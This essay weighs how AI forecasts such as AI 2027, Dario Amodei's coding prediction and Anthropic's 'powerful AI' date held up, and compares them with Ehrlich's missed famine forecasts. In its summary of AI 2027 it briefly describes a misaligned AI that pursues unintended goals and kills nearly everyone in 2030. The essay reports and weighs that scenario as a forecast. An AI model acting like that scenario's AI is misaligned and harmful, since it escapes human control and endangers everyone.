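The Ehrlichs' book included several scenarios alongside its forecasts, with nuclear war and plague among the disasters, and a disclaimer that "none of them will come true as stated". In their 2009 article, "The Population Bomb Revisited", they complained that critics had treated the scenarios as failed predictions anyway. They called using scenarios their biggest tactical error and conceded that the scenarios were far off, especially in timing.

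The complaint is fair, but it covers only the scenarios. The forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve was in the prologue, where the Ehrlichs stated their own views and gave no such warning.

In the same article the Ehrlichs wrote that perhaps the book's worst flaw was that it had been "much too optimistic". Their main example was the climate. They had given greenhouse gases little space in 1968, but by 2009 they expected catastrophic disruption. Climate disruption may be a good reason to worry, but it doesn't defend the forecast of famine in the 1970s, because it is a different harm at a later date. If forecasters can substitute a new harm after every miss, no outcome could show them wrong, since something in the world is always getting worse.

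Anyone judging AI 2027 therefore needs to know what its authors claimed outside the story, and whether their forecasts still referred to the same event once progress fell behind the scenario.

### What the forecasters claimed in April 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, led AI 2027. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research. The systems nearly automate coding by early 2027, and China steals the leading model. OpenBrain's systems then design better successors, and by December 2027 the AI far surpasses people at every mental task. By then it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep racing China. In one ending they do, and nearly everyone dies in 2030. In the other they slow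 down for a few months and keep control.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their "best guess" on the front page and wrote that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They were therefore making a claim about the real future, though its strength is harder to judge. In a footnote on the same page, quoted in a discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, they wrote that their medians were "somewhat longer" than the scenario's timeline and that the scenario showed "something like our mode".

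The median and mode of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, the single most likely year. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50 percent. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive much later.

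Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more readable, was blunter when the scenario was published. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he explained that Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI abilities had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". The rest of the team had later medians. Eli Lifland, who did much of the modelling, had a median of 2031 for AGI, by which the team means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. Alexander suggested readers think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

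On that description, the team saw roughly one chance in five that events would move as fast as in the story or faster. If 2027 ends without an explosion, the miss will be only weak evidence against them. A sceptic who gave it one chance in a hundred would have assigned a quiet 2027 a probability of 0.99, compared with the team's 0.80, so that outcome would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the explosion does happen in 2027, the ratio will be 20 in the team's favour. Kokotajlo and colleagues thus stood to gain far more from being right than they could lose from being wrong. That is a reasonable position for anyone who takes an unlikely event seriously, but it is hard to reconcile with putting the year in the title.

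Lifland later said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team had tried to write what they thought was most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of governments. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. For example, he put the chance that an AI would end up with the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. They also didn't want to simply pick the most likely event for every month, because that would produce a future in which nothing strange ever happens. An event with a 3 percent chance each month has about a two in three chance of happening at least once in three years.

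The deaths in 2030 are among the scenario's details. Lifland estimated the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than half, and said that many of the authors put it close to half when they wrote the scenario. On why the AI in the story waits two years to act, he said they had not thought much about the exact timing. So humanity's survival past 2030 would not refute any team member's forecast. The arrival dates for the technology are different because the team published probabilities for them.

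AI 2027 should also be held to its dates because Alexander had used the accuracy of an earlier scenario as evidence of Kokotajlo's skill. He introduced Kokotajlo to readers through "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario from 2021, and wrote that "He got it all right", before listing some exceptions. For instance, Kokotajlo had put American limits on chip exports about two years too late and had expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. If matches between a scenario and later events count in a forecaster's favour, mismatches have to count against him. To their credit, Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted this and later graded AI 2027 themselves.

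### The model behind the date

The team also published research supplements and code with the story, which made the date look like the result of a calculation. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised the timing model in detail.

The model started from work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025 the horizon for 80 percent success was about 15 minutes. The modellers gave roughly 40 percent weight to a curve on which the horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite around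 the start of 2029.

titotal's objection was that this happens wherever the curve starts. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and ran the code again. The median for a superhuman coder (an AI that does a research engineer's job far faster and more cheaply than a person) moved to 2035, but the likeliest date was still the middle of 2026. The modellers had also treated the 10 percent as certain, though few numbers in the model mattered more. titotal then fitted a different accelerating curve to the same 11 data points. It matched them about as well and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, not an infinite one.

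The team had described fitting a curve to scores on a research engineering test, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by hand. A graph of time horizons that accompanied the story, which Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as new systems came out, did not come from the model either. Lifland compared it with real runs of the model and agreed that it did not represent them.

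Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for the errors and corrected several of them, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of the technical criticisms but rejected almost all of the argument that such exercises have little value. He said the team had produced the timing forecast late, when moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly used it to explain reasoning they had already done.

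The date came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024, so a broken model does not refute it. But readers who trusted the date because of the model had less reason to do so than they supposed. titotal objected to presenting a rough model as rigorous research and to readers basing life decisions on it, but not to people sketching imagined futures.

### An old mode and a new median

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. The *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, in a story that the *Irish Examiner* also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story compared the original scenario's date of 2027 with the new forecast of the early 2030s for AI that codes on its own, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. That headline was odd, since the article acknowledged that the new forecast had no date for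 the destruction of humanity.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that journalists had compared the mode of its old forecast with the new model's output when every setting was at its median. The website had also displayed results from Lifland's settings, which several newspapers mistook for Kokotajlo's.

The reporters were right that the forecasters had moved their dates back, but they overstated how far. The size of the change depends on which figures are compared. The newspaper's figures suggest a slip of six or seven years for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year, or mode, was still around 2028 or 2029, a slip of one or two years.

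The footnote about the mode had been on the front page from the start, so the team did not invent the distinction after the dates began to slip. In November 2025, two months before these articles, the team also added a prominent note there to the same effect. The *Guardian*'s reporter even mentioned that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess, but made the comparison anyway. Lifland called the name "a contributing factor" in readers' fixation on the date, which seems too mild. The team should have expected the public to remember the year in the title, since it gave its median in a footnote that few people would read.

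### The February 2026 grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project on 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the scenario's first nine months. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, where 100 percent means on schedule and 50 percent means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65 percent.

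The largest miss on a public test was SWE-bench Verified, on which AI systems repair real faults in software. The team predicted that the best score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, although investors valued the company at $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly on schedule.

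The score for time horizons depends on which curve is used, because the published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 66 percent of the predicted speed on the published curve and 104 percent on a corrected curve from the April 2025 model. Lifland and Kokotajlo rightly reported both numbers. They had found the error in 2025 thanks to a critic, so they can't have invented the correction to rescue a bad score. Still, anyone who used the published graph to decide how worried to be was relying on a forecast that was too fast.

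The least encouraging result was for uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up the work of building AI. Uplift drives the intelligence explosion in the scenario, but it had advanced at only about 17 percent of the predicted pace. Much of the shortfall came from the team lowering its estimate of the starting point. After AI 2027 was published, METR reported an experiment in which programmers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the lower starting estimate "arguably" made the grade too harsh, since uplift did rise during 2025. That may be so, but misjudging the present is still an error that matters for a forecast of the future.

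Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, so their verdict that most of the descriptive ones were on schedule deserves some caution. They admitted that one was easy and that they had expected a wider gap between the leading American companies. For the 15 quantitative predictions, though, they chose a method that lowered their result. The mean across all 15 was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent, but they averaged by category instead because seven of the predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated a simple average.

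In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing those times by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which is late 2027 and mid-2029. The table also gives the dates for the lowest of the February averages and for two faster rates.

| Pace compared with the story | Climb begins | Superintelligence |
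|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | late 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | late 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

The calculation assumes that a single ratio holds throughout, which there is little reason to expect. Progress in the scenario accelerates because AI does more and more of the research, so if that feedback is weaker than expected, the later stages will be delayed more than the earlier ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the climb to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

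### Revisions in both directions

Most forecasters whose dates slip move them further away. The AI Futures Project has kept a record of its medians for AGI, so readers can check whether Kokotajlo and Lifland did the same. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
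|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, Lifland partly because of the corrections to the model. In April 2026 they moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited the sudden popularity of coding agents and faster growth in METR's time horizons, which Kokotajlo now thought were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

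Some of Kokotajlo's shift came from reducing the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. He cut it from three years to one because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at 4 months each, this change alone brings the date forward by roughly six months. He may be right about the new requirement, but he based it on his impression of a model rather than on a measured trend.

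In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and re-estimated the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. They conceded that the chapter on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government pools its companies' AI work, appeared to be wrong.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's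 entire human research staff in 2027, and put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

The forecasters had been surprised again, this time because events moved faster than their model allowed. They responded differently from the Ehrlichs, who claimed to have been "much too optimistic" and switched from warning about famine to warning about climate disruption. Lifland and colleagues are still forecasting the automation of AI research, and had written that their model was wrong about it. But they moved their dates by years within months, so their earlier medians were of little use for planning.

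The new forecast has critics too. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people were drawing too much from them. METR's evidence concerns AI that does AI research, while many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time think the obstacle comes later, in fields where data is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thought that extra computing power for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to the acceleration, which may not be self-reinforcing. The first objection is stronger because, even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't follow that automating AI research will produce AI that outdoes experts in every field. It bears less on the narrower forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026)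 collects the views of forecasters who had sharply shortened their timelines and of a good number of sceptics.

Forecasters are right to revise their forecasts often, but if only the newest version counts, the predicted date can keep moving back before it arrives. Each version should therefore be judged separately. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of 2028 can be judged at the end of 2028, whatever he has written since, and his January 2026 median of December 2030 will count against him if AGI comes much sooner.

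### New measures and a new condition

Two of the changes made in August 2026 could protect the forecast from failure, whether or not anyone meant them to.

One was a change in how the team estimated the date of the Automated Coder. Until then they had relied on METR's time horizons. They now added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up coding. They had good reasons. Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and the answer varies greatly with the assumed shape of the curve. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

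The simplest form of the new method extrapolates uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 2 is therefore a gain of 1 over working without AI. Kokotajlo assumed that this gain doubles every 5 months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. Growing from a gain of 1 in August 2026 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

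The forecast depends on the starting uplift, and estimates of that differ widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. The same calculation gives the autumn of 2027 if the starting uplift is 4, and the spring of 2030 if it is 1.04. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Their forecast now relies much less on a published test and much more on uplift, which outsiders know mainly from company surveys and the forecasters' own estimates. This will make it harder for anyone else to show that the forecast is wrong.

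Kokotajlo was reassured that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because he chose the settings for each. The team admitted that their existing views might have subconsciously biased their choices, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while making them.

The team also changed what it graded. In August it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well. It makes sense to drop predictions once their dates have passed, but the rise from 65 percent to 70 or more is partly due to this change. The team's biggest error in August was on how much the public cares about AI, as measured by a survey. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to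 them than a year before, and one of them later suggested that the category should not have counted towards the pace at all. There is a case for excluding it, since AI does not improve faster when more people worry about it, but the team should have made that case before the survey result came in.

The team also changed what it was forecasting. In January 2026 it had defined its overall forecasts as being about "what will happen in the world". In August it announced that from then on its dates would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. The team admitted that it had been unclear. Its supporting documents implied that it had allowed for such delays, but it had hardly thought about them, and some members had assumed there would be none.

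A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because the government needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. The team also announced the condition before the dates arrived, so it is not an excuse made after a miss. But the condition changes what would count as a miss. In November Lifland and colleagues forecast automated AI research in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same article called for an industry-wide pause. If companies take that advice, 2027 can end without the predicted AI and the forecast will not count as a miss. If companies only delay a few releases, or a government holds up one model for testing, people will disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial".

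The new condition can't be applied retroactively to the April 2025 forecasts. AI 2027 already included government actions, and in the ending where people slow AI development, they do so only after AI has automated coding. A pause in early 2027 would therefore depart from the original scenario, and it would not excuse the scenario's dates if they proved wrong.

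## Missed dates and the defence that a forecast was early

A forecaster whose deadline has passed can give up the date and keep the rest of the forecast, as Paul Ehrlich did for about half a century. Some dated forecasts about AI have now missed their deadlines too, and enough has happened since to check whether those forecasters were early or wrong.

### Ehrlich's account of timing

The abstract of *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009) calls the basic message of *The Population Bomb* "even more important today than it was forty years ago". In 2018, according to *Reason*, Ehrlich told the *Guardian* that "many details and timings of events" in the book were wrong, but he stood by its argument and called the collapse of civilisation within decades a near certainty.

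Ehrlich gave his fullest explanation in 2015, to the documentary series Retro Report. *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015), a *New York Times* article about the episode republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that he said such timetables don't matter, because an ecologist understands them in a "very, very different" way from most people. Econlib (2015) transcribed the example he gave, which was his reply to critics who had mocked his old offer to bet that England would not exist in 2000. He said that 2000 "was only 14 years ago".

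Ehrlich made his forecasts to the general public, using ordinary dates. In 1970 he gave the world 15 years before "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". He also forecast that 65 million Americans would be among those who starved in the 1970s. Ecologists do study changes that take centuries, and a species can be doomed long before its last member dies, but nobody hearing these forecasts would have guessed that he meant the dates in a special sense.

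Much of his case for compulsory population control also depended on the dates. In 1968 he wanted population control at home, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Compulsion is much easier to defend if famine is a few years away than if it might come in a century or two, when there would be time to try gentler methods.

In the same documentary, Stewart Brand asked how many years must pass without the world ending to show that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) says in Ehrlich's favour that his past error is a good reason for scepticism but doesn't prove him wrong now. Both points can be right, and a little arithmetic shows how.

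If a theory gives catastrophe a 50 percent chance in each decade, the chance of five quiet decades in a row is 1 in 32. On a rival theory in which no catastrophe was coming, five quiet decades were certain, so they favour the rival by a likelihood ratio of 32. They don't refute the first theory, but someone who started out 90 percent sure of it should end up about 22 percent sure. A forecaster can avoid this loss of confidence by lowering the chance per decade after every miss, but that means gradually abandoning the original theory.

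### Which way events moved after the deadline

Judging a missed forecast only by how many years have passed ignores the direction of events since the deadline. If the forecaster was merely early, events should be moving towards the forecast, and if they are moving away, the reason behind it was probably wrong.

The defence that the famine forecast was early fails, because famine deaths fell in each of the next three decades and were still far lower in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

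The test works only if people measure the thing the forecaster named, so worsening climate change can't vindicate a forecast of famine. It also works badly for sudden disasters. Nuclear war has killed no one since 1945, but people couldn't tell from that record whether another was coming. For such disasters, the forecaster has to say in advance which events should come first.

Getting the direction right isn't enough either. Nearly any forecast of technical progress will look better as time passes, so it also matters how long the delay was relative to the predicted wait. A one-year delay is trivial for a fifty-year forecast but serious for a six-month one.

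### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said of a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). In twelve months, he added, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

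The deadline for the 90 percent forecast was therefore September 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere, which is the natural reading of an answer about employment. One of its captions also changed his "may" about the following year to "will".

When the deadline came, Amodei said that the forecast had come true. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collected his statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October. In September Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied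 that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Most listeners had taken the forecast, made seven months earlier, to apply to the whole world.

Greenblatt judged the forecast by the reading most favourable to Amodei, that it was about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it had failed. He estimated, from Amodei's remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. The share was probably closer to 90 percent if one counted every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, but people don't usually count a programmer's output that way.

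The forecast was much less accurate for the world as a whole. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence for the exact figures, but the forecast would still be wrong unless they were far too low.

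Greenblatt also considered how much the miss should count against Amodei. He read "three to six months" as implying roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and estimated that the miss favoured his own more doubtful forecast by "a little over 1 bit". One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so the miss was a little more than twice as probable on Greenblatt's view as on Amodei's, which is modest evidence against Amodei's judgement. Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit the miss.

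Later figures show that Amodei's forecast was early, at least about his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives figures for merged code from before the forecast and from more than a year after it.

| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | low single digits | merged code | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines | Redwood Research (estimate) |
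| May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | over 90% | code contributions | Anthropic's share-sale filing |

LeMagIT used the last figure in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). If that figure is comparable with the May figure, Anthropic passed 90 percent between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, at least twice the longest time he had predicted. Greenblatt's guess of 9 to 15 months was closer.

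All but one of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from appearing to progress quickly, and outsiders can't inspect its code. But in June Anthropic was more careful than Amodei had been on stage, and it made the distinction Greenblatt had asked for. It explained that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code, and it reported the lower figure for merged lines instead.

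Amodei could therefore have said, as Ehrlich did, that he had the right trend and the wrong date, and the evidence would have supported that defence. Instead he claimed success before his forecast had come true. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a trend lasting a decade, but it would excuse almost any error in a forecast about the next six months.

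The share of code written by AI also shows less about productivity than it seems to. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) calculated a more than twofold gain even after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, but listed reasons this might also be too high. For instance, AI may use twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, or staff may produce code of little research value because they enjoy making it.

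### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has a much larger forecast that is still unresolved. In March 2025, in its advice to the White House on AI policy, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

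Greenblatt found in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that Anthropic stated the forecast more strongly in some documents than in others. Its blog post said "we expect" and credited the claim to an essay by Amodei. But the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The formal submission to the White House said that it "could" emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Amodei predicted it within two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, it would miss the date in the blog post but fall within the range Amodei gave in person.

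Greenblatt therefore wrote a version that people could score. He took powerful AI to mean systems that can do AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, all with virtually no human help. The forecast fails if AI is obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 percent, and put his own at 6 percent.

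On those numbers, a miss would favour Greenblatt's forecast over Anthropic's by a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, while powerful AI arriving on time would favour Anthropic's by about 8. Greenblatt pointed out that one miss would not discredit Anthropic's whole outlook.

Anthropic had published no milestones for 2026, so Greenblatt created some. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60 percent of its length and worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027.

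| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | not stated as a single figure here | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | not stated as a single figure here | Virtually all AI research and development |

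Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this, so that December 2026 would look much like the row for March.

Greenblatt's forecast was too cautious. He had extended METR's trend and expected AI to manage 16-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, but METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, could already handle "at least" 16 hours. By then Greenblatt had changed his mind. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that AI had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work in large software projects he had set it, although the code was poor. For work that was easy to check, he had expected AI to handle tasks about four times longer than METR's results implied, but the factor seemed to be about 20.

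He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30. He didn't go higher because the same systems were much weaker at tasks that needed good judgement. On a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of their effort on small adjustments instead of looking for better ideas. Anthropic described a similar gap in June, saying that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals.

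In December 2026 the forecast is still open. Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected, but probably slower than his milestones for Anthropic required. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plans to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build its own successors, which suggests that it has not yet automated its research. The AI Futures Project expects AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, so Anthropic could still be right, or off by only a few months. But automating AI research is only one part of the definition, and AI would also have to do most remote science and office work by July.

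### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave dates for his predictions early in his career, though he now avoids doing so. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. Two years later he thought his own small institute could build an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

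The nanotechnology forecast fails in the same way as the famine forecast. Its deadline passed 16 years ago, and nobody is close to building such machines. The AI forecast is harder to judge. AI has come much closer to what Yudkowsky described, so he was right to take the possibility seriously when few others did. But he was wrong about how it would happen, because a handful of people with little money never came close to building it. Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that researchers once trained models for $1,000 or $10,000, and that the cost was now approaching $10 billion.

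People who replied to Garfinkel objected that he was judging Yudkowsky by views Yudkowsky had held when very young and had long since rejected, and that the list left out what Yudkowsky had got right. These are fair objections to treating the list as a complete record, and Yudkowsky did drop the forecasts, whereas Ehrlich defended his for decades. But Garfinkel was asking how far readers should defer to Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will kill everyone, and it is relevant to that question that he was once very confident in a different forecast of extinction. The evidence is weak because it is old, and it bears more on his judgement than on his present arguments.

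It is too early to judge his later remark that children conceived in 2022 had a fair chance of reaching kindergarten. Pessimists Archive wrote that they had "only" a fair chance, but the words it quoted from him do not include "only". Even if all these children start school, that will be at most mild evidence against him, because he gave them a fair chance of doing so.

### Sceptics who declared victory too soon

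Critics of AI forecasts have also misjudged dates. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people had expected a bigger advance. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the "doomer" story of a rapid take-off was wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

Neither could have known this, because the best-known forecasts put a rapid take-off in 2027 or later and no deadline had passed. A single disappointing release was weak evidence of slower progress, though the AI Futures Project did move its dates back that year.

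In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, based on interviews with prominent people who worry about AI. Some had pushed their predicted dates later, but they were still worried. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that if astronomers saw a huge asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, nobody would ask them to bring it up again in 2066.

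Russell is right that a distant danger can justify preparation now. But Ehrlich could have made the same argument about the famine he predicted, and it would not have been evidence that the famine was coming. Astronomers who warn about an asteroid are credible because they can measure its path and show that it is still approaching. People who warn about AI need comparable evidence, and in 2026 they obtained some for the growth of AI's abilities. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months, then began doubling about every four. Anthropic's models could complete tasks of an hour and a half in early 2025 and tasks of 12 hours a year later.

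Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, which fits Amodei's record on code. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic about the technology than most people, but he also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

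On these results, a person who took AI forecasts at face value in 2025 would have been more accurate than one who dismissed them on the usual complaint that forecasters always expect too much, too soon. But 18 months is a short period, and forecasts made during a burst of rapid progress will tend to look too low. Todd's examples are also about test scores and revenue, not harm.

### Why a new capability does not confirm a forecast of harm

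Most of the evidence that AI forecasters were merely early, or even too cautious, is about what AI can do. Someone who warns of catastrophe is also predicting what those capabilities will cause.

Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe by that route is 10 percent. If powerful AI then arrives, the overall chance rises to 25 percent, which is a good reason to worry more. But optimists and pessimists disagree about how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe once it arrives, and its arrival alone gives neither side a reason to change that estimate.

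Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that powerful AI might help defeat cancer, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. Yudkowsky thinks that AI smarter than people would most likely kill everyone. Both expected AI to become extremely capable, so its progress does little to settle which of them is right about the consequences, though it does count against people who thought it would stall.

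Fortune introduced Amodei's coding forecast as one that could eliminate thousands of software jobs. Amodei said in March 2025 that programmers would become more productive as long as AI still needed them for part of the job, but that AI would eventually take over those parts too. Claude did come to write most of Anthropic's code, and the company's engineers moved to directing and reviewing its work. In September, Amodei complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic "didn't fire 90% of the engineers". Neither the engineers' continued employment nor the share of code Claude writes shows whether his longer-term worry about jobs is right.

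The Ehrlichs' forecast had the same gap. They expected the population to keep growing, and it more than doubled, so someone who checked only that number would have thought the famine was coming.

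## Claims that safety measures prevented the harm

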